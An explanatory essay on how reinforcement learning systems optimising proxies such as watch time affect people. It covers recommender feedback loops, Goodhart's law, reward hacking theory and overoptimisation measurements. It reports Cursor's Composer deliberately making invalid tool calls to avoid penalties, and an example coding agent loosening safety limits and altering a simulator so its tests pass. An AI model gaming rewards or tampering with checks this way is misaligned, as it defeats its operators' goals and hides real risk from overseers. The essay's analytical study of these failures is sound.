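# How reinforcement learning systems that optimise proxy measures affect the people subject to them

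## How reward shapes what a system does

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds shifts towards actions that increase it. For a long time, its best-known uses were games and robots. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, now counts it among the central frameworks of modern AI. Some systems trained this way affect people by picking the next video they see, answering their questions, assigning them work or setting the prices they pay.

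When an RL system acts on people, its reward is usually something easy to count, such as minutes watched. The operator (the company or public body that chooses the reward and runs the system) often wants something much harder to count. How the system affects people depends a good deal on how closely the reward matches what the operator wants, and on whether the operator wants what those people want.

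### A video app, step by step

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. When a viewer opens the app, a video starts. The viewer can swipe to skip it; if they watch to the end, the next one plays. The software that picks the videos is the *agent*, and each pick is an *action*. The *state* is the information on which the next pick depends, here the record of what the viewer has watched and skipped. It leaves out a lot, such as whether the viewer is tired or has an exam in the morning. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick a video based on the state.

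A programmer could write that rule by hand, for example by having the app show recent videos on whichever topic the viewer most often watches to the end. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the viewer may get bored of the topic and will never come across others they might have liked. With RL, the designer writes only a loose template for the policy, with many adjustable settings, and chooses a reward, most naturally total watch time. The training procedure then finds the settings. This makes the method attractive for human affairs, where nobody has equations for what a listener or a viewer will do next. But it also means that the designer no longer decides what the app does, only how its success is measured.

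Doing well is a matter of totals. The quantity that training pushes up is the *return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the system counts consequences. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 10, and the tenth reward counts about 39% as much as the first.

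The horizon, or how far ahead the system counts reward, can change which clip an app shows. Suppose a news clip holds a viewer for 2 minutes and brings them back for 2 minutes every day, while a prank clip holds them for 6 minutes, after which they have had enough and delete the app. If the reward is minutes watched, discounted by a factor γ for each day of delay, the news habit is worth 2/(1 − γ) and the prank is worth 6. At γ = 0.5 the news is worth 4, so the app shows the prank. At γ = 0.9, a longer horizon, the news is worth 20, so the app shows the news. The longer horizon is better for the viewer here, but only because they leave after the prank. If prank clips formed a compulsive habit, the longer horizon would give them more credit for the future minutes spent watching.

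The app does not know any of these figures in advance and has to estimate them. A simple method keeps a score, Q, for each clip, and after each showing moves the score part of the way towards the reward that came in:

Q ← Q + 0.5(r − Q)

Both scores start at zero. Someone watches the news clip for 2 minutes, and its score becomes 0 + 0.5(2 − 0) = 1. Someone watches the prank clip for 6 minutes, and its score becomes 3. The app shows the clip with the higher score, so it shows the prank clip. If people keep watching it for 6 minutes each time, its score rises to 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6.

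That update does not depend on whether the viewer was glad to have watched. Six minutes of laughing and six minutes of waiting for something to happen both enter it as a 6. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, a YouTube director described people who stay with a video for a payoff that never arrives, and said the company did not want to assume that all watch time is valuable.

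The news clip's estimate is stuck at 1, although its usual reward is 2, because the app has stopped showing it. Its first viewer may also have been interrupted by a phone call. To guard against such errors, RL systems use some of their actions for *exploration*, trying options that do not currently have the highest estimate, for example by picking a clip at random one time in ten. Exploration loses a few points in a game, but with people it amounts to running experiments on them, and Gilbert and colleagues note that nobody holds technology companies to the established ethical standards for human-subject research when they do it.

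The update above uses only the immediate reward. A common method accounts for later consequences by replacing r with r plus γ times the highest score available in the next state. The rest of the update is unchanged, and it still omits anything the reward doesn't measure.

Some goals, such as answering a question helpfully, cannot be measured by a simple count. Engineers can instead collect people's judgements of many outputs, train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which outputs people will approve, and use its predictions as the reward. Chat assistants learn from human approval in this way. The r in the formula is then an estimate of what someone would say they liked.

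### When prediction turns into steering

In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues described Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat as matching content to users by supervised learning, which trains a model on past examples labelled with the right answer and grades it on accuracy. Many of the feeds that people worry about were therefore not, strictly, reinforcement learning systems. Full reinforcement learning was awkward for them because there were millions of videos to choose from, human behaviour was poorly understood, and engineers could retrain the largest models once a day at most.

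In principle, a supervised model only has to predict watch time, such as 2 minutes for the news clip and 6 for the prank, whereas an RL system is trained to increase it. The supervised model's accuracy would be the same if everybody watched the news.

The difference between predicting behaviour and influencing it shrinks once a predictor is used to make decisions, as when an operator ranks clips by predicted watch time. When engineers retrain the model on what people watched under that ranking, it learns from behaviour that it helped to cause. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats it as a shift in the data caused by the deployed model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the version most relevant to feeds, the self-fulfilling loop. The model predicts that a clip will be a hit, so the app puts it at the top.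 People watch it partly because it is at the top, and the next batch of data confirms the prediction.

Such a loop can settle or keep growing, depending on how strongly predictions affect viewing. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that people spend αf* + βf minutes on a clip. Here f* is a part that does not depend on the model (video quality, perhaps), α is its weight, f is the model's current prediction, and β is how strongly a high prediction increases viewing by making the clip more prominent. If the model is trained to minimise squared error, each retraining sets the new prediction equal to that sum. Suppose α = 1 and f* = 2 minutes. With β = 0.5, predictions starting from zero run 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and settle at 4, double the value of f*. With β = 1.2, they run 2, 4.4, 7.28 and keep growing.

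Hardt proves that even the second case can be stabilised. Engineers can add a penalty δ on large predictions, so that each retraining divides the result by 1 + δ. For positive feedback, any δ above β − 1 makes the predictions converge to a multiple of f*. If β is the same for every clip, the final ranking follows the clips' natural appeal, and the feedback only makes the predictions larger.

This is a good answer to the fear that every feedback loop must spiral, but it is less reassuring for viewers. Hardt also treats the case in which feedback differs from item to item, where the order can change. Without a penalty, a clip with a pull of 2 and β = 0.2 settles at 2.5, while a clip with a pull of 1.5 and β = 0.6 settles at 3.75. The stable part of watch time is only the part the model did not cause. Good reporting attracts some of that watch time, but so does anything people find hard to put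 down.

Another worry is that a system graded on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but also if its influence leaves it with users who are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a very small test of which training procedures would lead a model to improve in the second way. The model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the right answer for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, so the model could make its later task easier by making an error now.

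Models trained in the ordinary way passed the test by leaving the bait alone. The team then trained a population of models side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth. Under this outer loop, the models often took the bait. In a simulated news recommender, the same change made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulator guaranteed some drift, so the experiment doesn't measure how much occurs on any real platform. It does show that changing the selection procedure can bring out the behaviour even when the metric stays the same. A firm that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever scores best is arguably running such an outer loop by hand.

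### A bad measure and a bad goal

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of a goal that is hard to measure. YouTube says one goal of its recommender is to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction, which its logs do not record directly. According to an employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*, the company optimised for clicks and views in 2011, which was "not that great of a metric". *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, mostly record quick, reactive choices, so a model that learns from them learns little about what people would choose on reflection.

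Two different things can go wrong here, and they call for different remedies.

A *proxy gap* is a difference between what the reward measures and the goal the operator meant it to serve. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found one while training its model Composer on live interactions with users. Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. The engineers at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Failed work earned a negative reward and a discarded example earned nothing, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by deliberately making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. (Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task one time in ten. Trying then earns −0.8 on average, while an invalid call earns 0.) Neither users nor Cursor wanted this, and the company fixed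 it by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other is a *conflict of interest*, in which the reward serves the operator's goal well but that goal works against the people subject to the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music service at work to listen to something calm. The service plays one track after another and earns advertising revenue for as long as the person keeps listening. If a different kind of music would keep them listening longer, the service earns more by playing that, and their work suffers. Listening time measures the company's goal well here, but that goal differs from the listener's.

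To separate the two, suppose the operator could measure its goal perfectly. Cursor's problem would disappear, but the music service would get better at keeping its listener from working. The business model alone does not necessarily create a conflict. The same paper considers a chatbot that charges per call, and observes that longer conversations also benefit a student who is learning from it.

It is often hard to tell whether a real system has a proxy gap. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers still have not settled whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours gripping videos that people don't value afterwards. If it favours such videos, that would be a proxy gap for a company that wanted satisfied viewers, but might not be for one that wanted advertising income. An outsider who sees only the reward cannot tell which of these the company wanted.

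People could still object to a system that had a perfect measure and shared their goal, because it might cross a social boundary. A *social boundary* is a limit, set by consent, custom or law, on which parts of people's lives a system may observe, influence or optimise. An app would cross one if, without permission, it worked out from someone's late-night scrolling that they were lonely and chose videos to cheer them up, even if the videos worked. Nathan Lambert, one of the white paper's four authors, described the engineer's view of a recommender in an earlier blog post, Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*: the consumer is the environment, the application is the agent, and money is the reward. Lambert found it troubling that companies would explore people's inner workings on those terms. Gilbert and colleagues raise the matter as a design question. Whoever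 specifies the state and the observations decides whether people and their behaviour fall inside the system's scope, and people may then find that a system has anticipated and shaped what they do without their consent.

### The 2022 white paper

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Nathan Lambert wrote *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* for policymakers. Its central claim is that the main risks of RL enter when designers specify the task, before the system has produced any output to inspect. The paper separates three kinds of feedback to show where these risks enter.

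*Control feedback* is the system reacting to what it observes under a fixed rule. A thermostat switches the furnace on when the room gets cold, and the video app plays something else when a viewer skips. *Behavioural feedback* changes the rule itself through trial and error, as when a smart thermostat adjusts how quickly it fires the furnace, or the app starts to score pranks higher. This makes responsibility less clear. The paper raises the question of who is responsible if someone begins watching violent extremist videos and the app learns to offer more, until the feed contains nothing else.

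*Exogenous feedback* occurs when the world around a system changes in response to it. Video makers who learn what a recommender favours may turn to outrage and conspiracy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a follow-up post on the white paper, adds the example of editors who rewrite headlines as clickbait once a news recommender optimises for clicks. The formal set-up treats the stock of articles as fixed, so the agent does not model this change. The post also points out that costs to people who never use the system do not appear in the reward, so training gives no weight to avoiding them.

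The paper then takes four choices that every designer makes and pairs each with a risk.

Gilbert and colleagues link the choice of horizon to what they call inappropriate flow, the movement of information between people and roles that had good reason to stay apart. A driverless car with too short a horizon may brake hard just before each stop sign, and one with too long a horizon may drive very slowly to save fuel for a junction miles away. In a feed, a longer horizon could let the system learn the signs that someone is about to log off and show them a video to keep them watching. Gilbert and colleagues expect this to blur the line between content that people value and recommendations that addict them. They think a short horizon gives some protection, because a system that responds only to the viewer as they are now cannot plan to change them over time. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues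 show that this protection has limits. In their second test, an agent could take more reward now or leave its future self better off, and some learners with γ at 0, which gives future reward no weight, still came to act as if the future counted.

The paper links the definition of rewards to *reward hacking*, which is gaining high reward in a way that fails the goal the reward was meant to serve. It illustrates this with an agent that should find its way through a maze but goes around the outside instead. Designers can check for reward hacking by removing parts of the reward one at a time and watching how the behaviour changes, though several versions may still look workable. Choosing among these versions means deciding what the activity is for, and the authors do not think engineers should decide that alone.

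The paper links pruning information, the decision to leave things out of what the system observes, to regulatory capture. The concern is that a system comes to dominate its field, and public bodies start to rebuild the field around whatever its sensors can detect. For example, a car that watches only the road surface is cheaper to train than one that also tracks pedestrians, but according to the follow-up post, it shifts the burden of staying safe from the car's designers to the people on foot.

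Training multiple agents raises the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once it becomes a target. Learning systems that respond to one another can go wrong faster than a regulator can step in. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to each other's behaviour and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value.

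This checklist is useful, but its pairings are loose. A badly chosen horizon can produce reward hacking just as a badly chosen reward can, and clickbait illustrates Goodhart's law even with only one learning system involved. The evidence of harm is also less direct than the paper's tone suggests. Gilbert and colleagues insist that the risks "are not speculative", and cite problems such as disturbing children's videos and claims of radicalisation on YouTube. But they then concede that the sites involved relied largely on supervised models fed with viewing histories, so in 2022 the argument that RL would make such problems worse was a forecast.

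The paper that proposes Reward Reports, documents stating what a system optimises and why, argues that reinforcement learning (RL) also works as a metaphor for a wider kind of automation, in which firms replace human judgement with automated decisions. For example, an engineer looks at last month's engagement figures, adjusts the ranking model, releases it, and checks the figures again. This loop has a policy, a reward and trial and error, with a person doing the part that an RL algorithm would do. The paper calls this "human-driven RL" and proposes that Reward Reports cover it too.

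The metaphor is so broad that a critic could fairly say it counts any business that watches its sales figures as doing reinforcement learning. Still, it fits the findings of Hardt and of Krueger and colleagues that a predictor's effects depend heavily on how people deploy, retrain and select it. Evidence from a feed that runs on retrained predictions is therefore relevant to what happens when a system optimises a proxy. It is a poorer guide to what a system would do if it could also plan, over months, how to change the person watching.

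## Why optimising a proxy can defeat the goal behind it

The idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions is older than machine learning. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, argued in a discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. At around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials base decisions about social programmes on a number, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. School tests, the usual example, are a fair guide to what pupils have learned until teachers start teaching to the test. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern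 about audits of British universities.

Campbell was thinking of people who change their behaviour because it is being measured. But searching hard for high scores can be enough to make a measure fail, even when nobody reacts to it.

### Three answers and a flawed score

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example in which an AI system answers a question in one of three ways, labelled here as good, fair and showy. Each answer has a true quality and a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, that earned approval in the training data without making the answer better. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

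| Answer | Share of outputs | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Showy | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward looks excellent on ordinary outputs. Its correlation with true quality is about 0.88, and it scores the good answer well above the fair one. But it gives its highest score to the showy answer, slightly above the good one, and a tester who read fifty answers would expect to see the showy answer once.

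Now let the system draw n answers at random and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. If a showy answer turns up among the n, it wins. The chance that none turns up is 0.98ⁿ. In that case a good answer wins, unless all n are fair, which has a chance of 0.49ⁿ. Putting these together:

expected quality = 0.4 + 0.5(0.98ⁿ) − 0.3(0.49ⁿ)

In Gans's paper, average quality is 0.743 with no selection and approaches 0.4 under extreme optimisation. The formula and figures below are new calculations from those numbers, not results in the paper.

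| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the showy answer wins | Expected reward | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Drawing more answers reduces the chance of having only fair ones, which raises quality, but it also makes a showy answer more likely to turn up, which lowers it. By the fourth draw, the chance of having only fair answers is down to 6%, so almost the only way to gain more reward is to find a showy answer. Quality peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 it is lower than with no selection.

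The reward rises at every step, including the steps that did the damage, so an operator who watched only the reward column would see only improvement.

### How good a proxy would have to be

One response is to look for a proxy that cannot fail like this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how demanding that is in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

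The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would get twice as much from the second option. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe even though it omits the kitchen. Whenever the robot cleans more of the counted rooms, the most it can give up is the kitchen, so the owner never ends up worse off.

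The reward that counts two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can vary its behaviour from day to day. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns less reward, 0.9 on average, but is worth more to the owner, at 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a system may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. Except in these two cases, some small change in those frequencies will raise one total and lower the other. Some other proxies are unhackable if the system is limited to a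 finite list of policies, as with the two-room reward.

The definition is strict, as the paper stresses. A proxy fails to meet it if any change in behaviour would raise the proxy score while setting back the goal, even if training would never find that change or the harm would be small. The theorem therefore shows that the proxy alone cannot provide a guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect that a given proxy will fail in practice.

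### What the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how large the loss can be. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The system increases the reward step by step towards its maximum.

They illustrate this with a content feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the reward includes those two. It leaves out community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity.

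Suppose the feed begins as a chronological list that scores high on diversity and well-being. The starting values below are made up to fit the paper's constraint.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

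At first the trade is good, because the feed loses 4 points of attributes it has plenty of and gains 8 points of attributes it lacks. By the end it loses 2 points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 of a point of reward. The system still makes that trade because its reward does not penalise the loss.

The theorem generalises the last two rows. For any fixed reward that omits at least one attribute, full optimisation eventually pushes total value below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result does not depend on the optimisation method or on which attributes the designers include.

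The second condition matters a lot because the theorem's unlimited losses require something outside the reward that can become very bad. In the table, diversity and well-being stop at zero, so the feed ends only a little worse than it began. Very bad outcomes seem implausible for the variety of a playlist, but much less so for the health of the people using a service.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider ways to avoid this problem. A system that held every omitted attribute constant would be safe, but it would need to know what those attributes were, which the designers have not told it. Alternatively, the operator can keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. They prove that this can bring steady gains, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast the operator reacts. YouTube's move away from clicks and views was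 arguably a revision of this kind. However, somebody has to notice that well-being is falling, and the designers left well-being out of the reward because it was so hard to measure.

### Errors at the extremes

Another line of theory compares how often a proxy is badly wrong with how often the goal is well served. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises proofs on this by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi. The proofs concern the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

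A high score can come from high quality or from a large error in the score. Suppose one output in ten has a quality of at least 1, and each further point is ten times rarer, so that a quality of at least 4 occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Suppose also that one output in a hundred has an error of at least 1, but doubling the size of the error makes it only four times rarer, so that an error of at least 4 occurs once in 1,600. High quality is then ten times as likely as a large error to explain a score around 1, but a large error is about six times as likely as high quality to explain a score around 4. Because the errors have the heavier tail, stricter selection for high scores increasingly selects for error.

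In the cases studied, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the proxy's errors have the heavier tail. If the goal's tail is heavier, optimising the proxy stays useful, however far it is taken. As the errors' tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. If errors and quality are independent, the selected outputs can fall back to average quality but no lower. They can end up worse than average only if large errors come with poor quality, as in the showy answer.

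Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error, and the point where optimisation turns harmful "cannot be located ex ante". They regard the harmful case as a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their argument about what can't be known in advance seems right. Their claim about the default is weaker, since it rests on an argument that errors can grow in many directions, and the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. An operator can still look for the turning point during training by checking samples against careful human judgement, although this finds it only once the system is close to it or past it.

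### A very capable optimiser

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to extremely capable systems and asks how much a designer would have to convey to make a reward safe for one. It considers rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the system achieved it. Such rewards are attractive because a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

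The paper attributes the danger to competence, comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward would do all it could to bring about whatever that reward favoured, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

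Their main theorem says that, to stay above the threshold, the reward must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what optimising a random reward would achieve. Roughly, the reward has to identify a safe outcome and a long list of backups, because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable.

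For example, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, any given outcome is reachable with a chance of one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, then D is about 4 bits and the reward needs at least 4 million bits. A judgement of which of two outputs is better carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but may be feasible. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list of backups might run to millions or billions. Their conclusion that safe rewards are impractical depends on numbers of this size, which the paper offers as illustrations, not measurements.

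The result also assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the system learns about its environment, and that the system then optimises it fully. It treats the value of each outcome as independent of the value of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the system no information about the next. Real reward models do generalise, which is why they are useful. The paper has a second theorem that allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and it argues that the number of backups would still be huge.

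In one example, an energy company rewards a coding agent for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a serious blackout grows. The company could forbid this trick after seeing it, but it could not list every such trick in advance.

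The paper's other main result, called Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. It proves that for any amount of information about the designer's wishes, however small, some reward containing no more than that amount does better than the uninformed baseline when combined with some limited degree of optimisation. This holds as long as the baseline policies differ in value. A limit on capability can therefore turn a dangerous proxy into a useful one, as stopping at four draws did with the flawed score. But the theorem only proves that a suitable reward and a suitable limit exist. A company that already has a reward cannot use the theorem to work out how capable its system may safely be.

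### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of *overoptimisation*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving. It studied language models trained on a learned reward. Measuring overoptimisation requires the true scores of a very large number of outputs, more than people can rate. Gao and colleagues therefore used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score the language model's outputs.

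They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model had moved from where it started. The usual measure of this is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the outputs the new policy gives. In Gans's example, a system that always gave the good answer would have a divergence of 0.71, because that answer's probability would have risen from 49% to 100%. A system that always gave the showy answer, which started at 2%, would have a divergence of 3.9.

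With d as the square root of the divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α measures how fast the true score climbs at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so the peak comes at about 150 draws and the return to zero at about 24 million.

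For the same distance moved, reinforcement learning improved and degraded the model more slowly than best-of-n did. Both coefficients in the curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the experimenters could predict the gold score. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The models drifted towards longer answers, but correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

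*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research since then. It reports that reward models that reason before giving a score did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but that this advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers optimised against them. The flawed score shows how this can happen, since its correlation of 0.88 on ordinary answers did not indicate what would happen with 100 draws. The survey describes eventual decline as a "structural guarantee" of optimising such rewards. That claim is too strong, because the curves are fits to experiments and the theory of tails includes cases with no decline.

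Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The gain is limited by either the amount of data or how far the system is allowed to move from its starting point, whichever sets the lower limit. Moving further when there is little data brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation, and extra data doesn't help if the allowance is small. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

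The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of selection. The rule for data fitted closely, explaining 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under either formula, the score rises slowly as data is added. A 500-fold increase in data, from the smallest dataset to the largest, raises √log M by only about 40%.

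Two of the three sets of experiments used a gold reward model in place of human judgement, and the third, the study of direct methods, used GPT-4. They show that when a system is optimised for one model's scores, those scores eventually diverge from another model's. This is good evidence for the general shape of the curve, but much weaker evidence about where the peak lies for real people, whose judgements are less consistent than a fixed model's. Aouad and colleagues suggest tests with human preferences as a next step.

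### Do most proxies work well enough?

An engineer could fairly reply that proxies are everywhere and most of them work. Gans proves that if the reward matches true quality exactly, training on it never lowers the expected value of the outputs, however hard one trains. In the measured curves, true quality rises at first, so an operator who stops before the peak gets a real improvement. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five but not in the other four.

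But whether a reward "works well enough" depends on how much it is optimised. The same flawed score works well at four draws and badly at a hundred. As models improve and computing gets cheaper, a reward is optimised harder without anyone deciding that it should be. It may also be hard to predict failure from a good record. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. The engineer is right that an imperfect proxy is often worth using, but its past success is a poor reason to leave it unchecked while the system optimising it gets stronger.

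The "true reward" in this research is whatever the designer or operator wants, so the results are about operators who fail to get what they want. The results reveal little about conflicts of interest, such as the music service's, in which people are worse off because an operator succeeds.

### Ways to limit optimisation, and their costs

If too much optimisation is the problem, the obvious remedy is to use less. Developers have three main ways of doing so.

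*Early stopping* means ending training, or the search for better outputs, before the proxy reaches its maximum. With the flawed score, true quality is highest when the search stops at four draws. Finding that peak requires an independent measure of true quality, and the operator used a proxy because such a measure was not readily available. Stopping slightly too early or too late makes little difference, since two draws and ten draws both give a quality of about 0.81. But no selection at all leaves quality 0.10 below the peak, while unlimited selection leaves it 0.44 below. An operator who cannot find the peak therefore has good reason to err towards stopping too early.

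The second way is a *penalty on distance from a reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Instead of maximising reward alone, training maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of distance. The resulting policy multiplies the original share of each output by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the shares to add up to one. An output that was originally very rare therefore needs a large advantage in reward to dominate. For Gans's three answers (again a new calculation), a heavy penalty of λ = 1 gives an average quality of 0.75, barely better than no training. At λ = 0.05 the quality is 0.86, slightly above the highest that best-of-n can reach. At 0.01 it falls to 0.78, and at 0.005 to 0.55. The penalty works only if someone picks the right weight,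 which cannot be determined from the reward.

The evidence from language models is less favourable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty seems to have had the same effect as stopping early.

The penalty for departing from the reference policy also discourages unusual outputs, whether or not they are bad. If the best answer to a question had a 2% share at the start, the penalty for moving to it would be exactly as large as the penalty for moving to the showy one. And if the reference policy already has a common fault, such as flattering people, the penalty does little to discourage it, because repeating that fault is only a small departure from the policy.

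The third way is to use a *less capable optimiser*, such as a smaller model or one with fewer options to search. Goldilocks' law gives this some theoretical support. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits how much good a system can do, but do not measure the loss. A weaker system is also not reliably safer, because it may miss elaborate exploits but still use crude ones. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer.

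Where goals vary between users or change over time, Gans suggests that it may be better to leave the underlying model broad and select among its outputs afterwards, according to what is wanted at the time. Training hard on one weighting of, say, helpfulness against caution makes a system worse for everyone who would weigh them differently. Selecting afterwards keeps options open, but it still needs a limit. Best-of-n sampling selects outputs in this way, and with a flawed score it lowered quality from 0.84 to 0.47.

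## How people's wants and behaviour change in response to a learning system

In practice, people change in response to a learning system, although the theory of flawed proxies mostly assumes that what they want from it stays the same. The system may change what they want, or they may work out how it responds to them and change their behaviour to get something out of it. Someone who watches more prank videos than a year ago may have acquired a taste for them, or may have noticed that watching one keeps politics out of the feed.

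### How a reward can favour changing people

A *preference shift* is a change in what people want caused by the system's own actions. A system trained to raise its total reward can gain from such a shift because people are part of the state. An action that changes them also changes how much reward later actions will bring.

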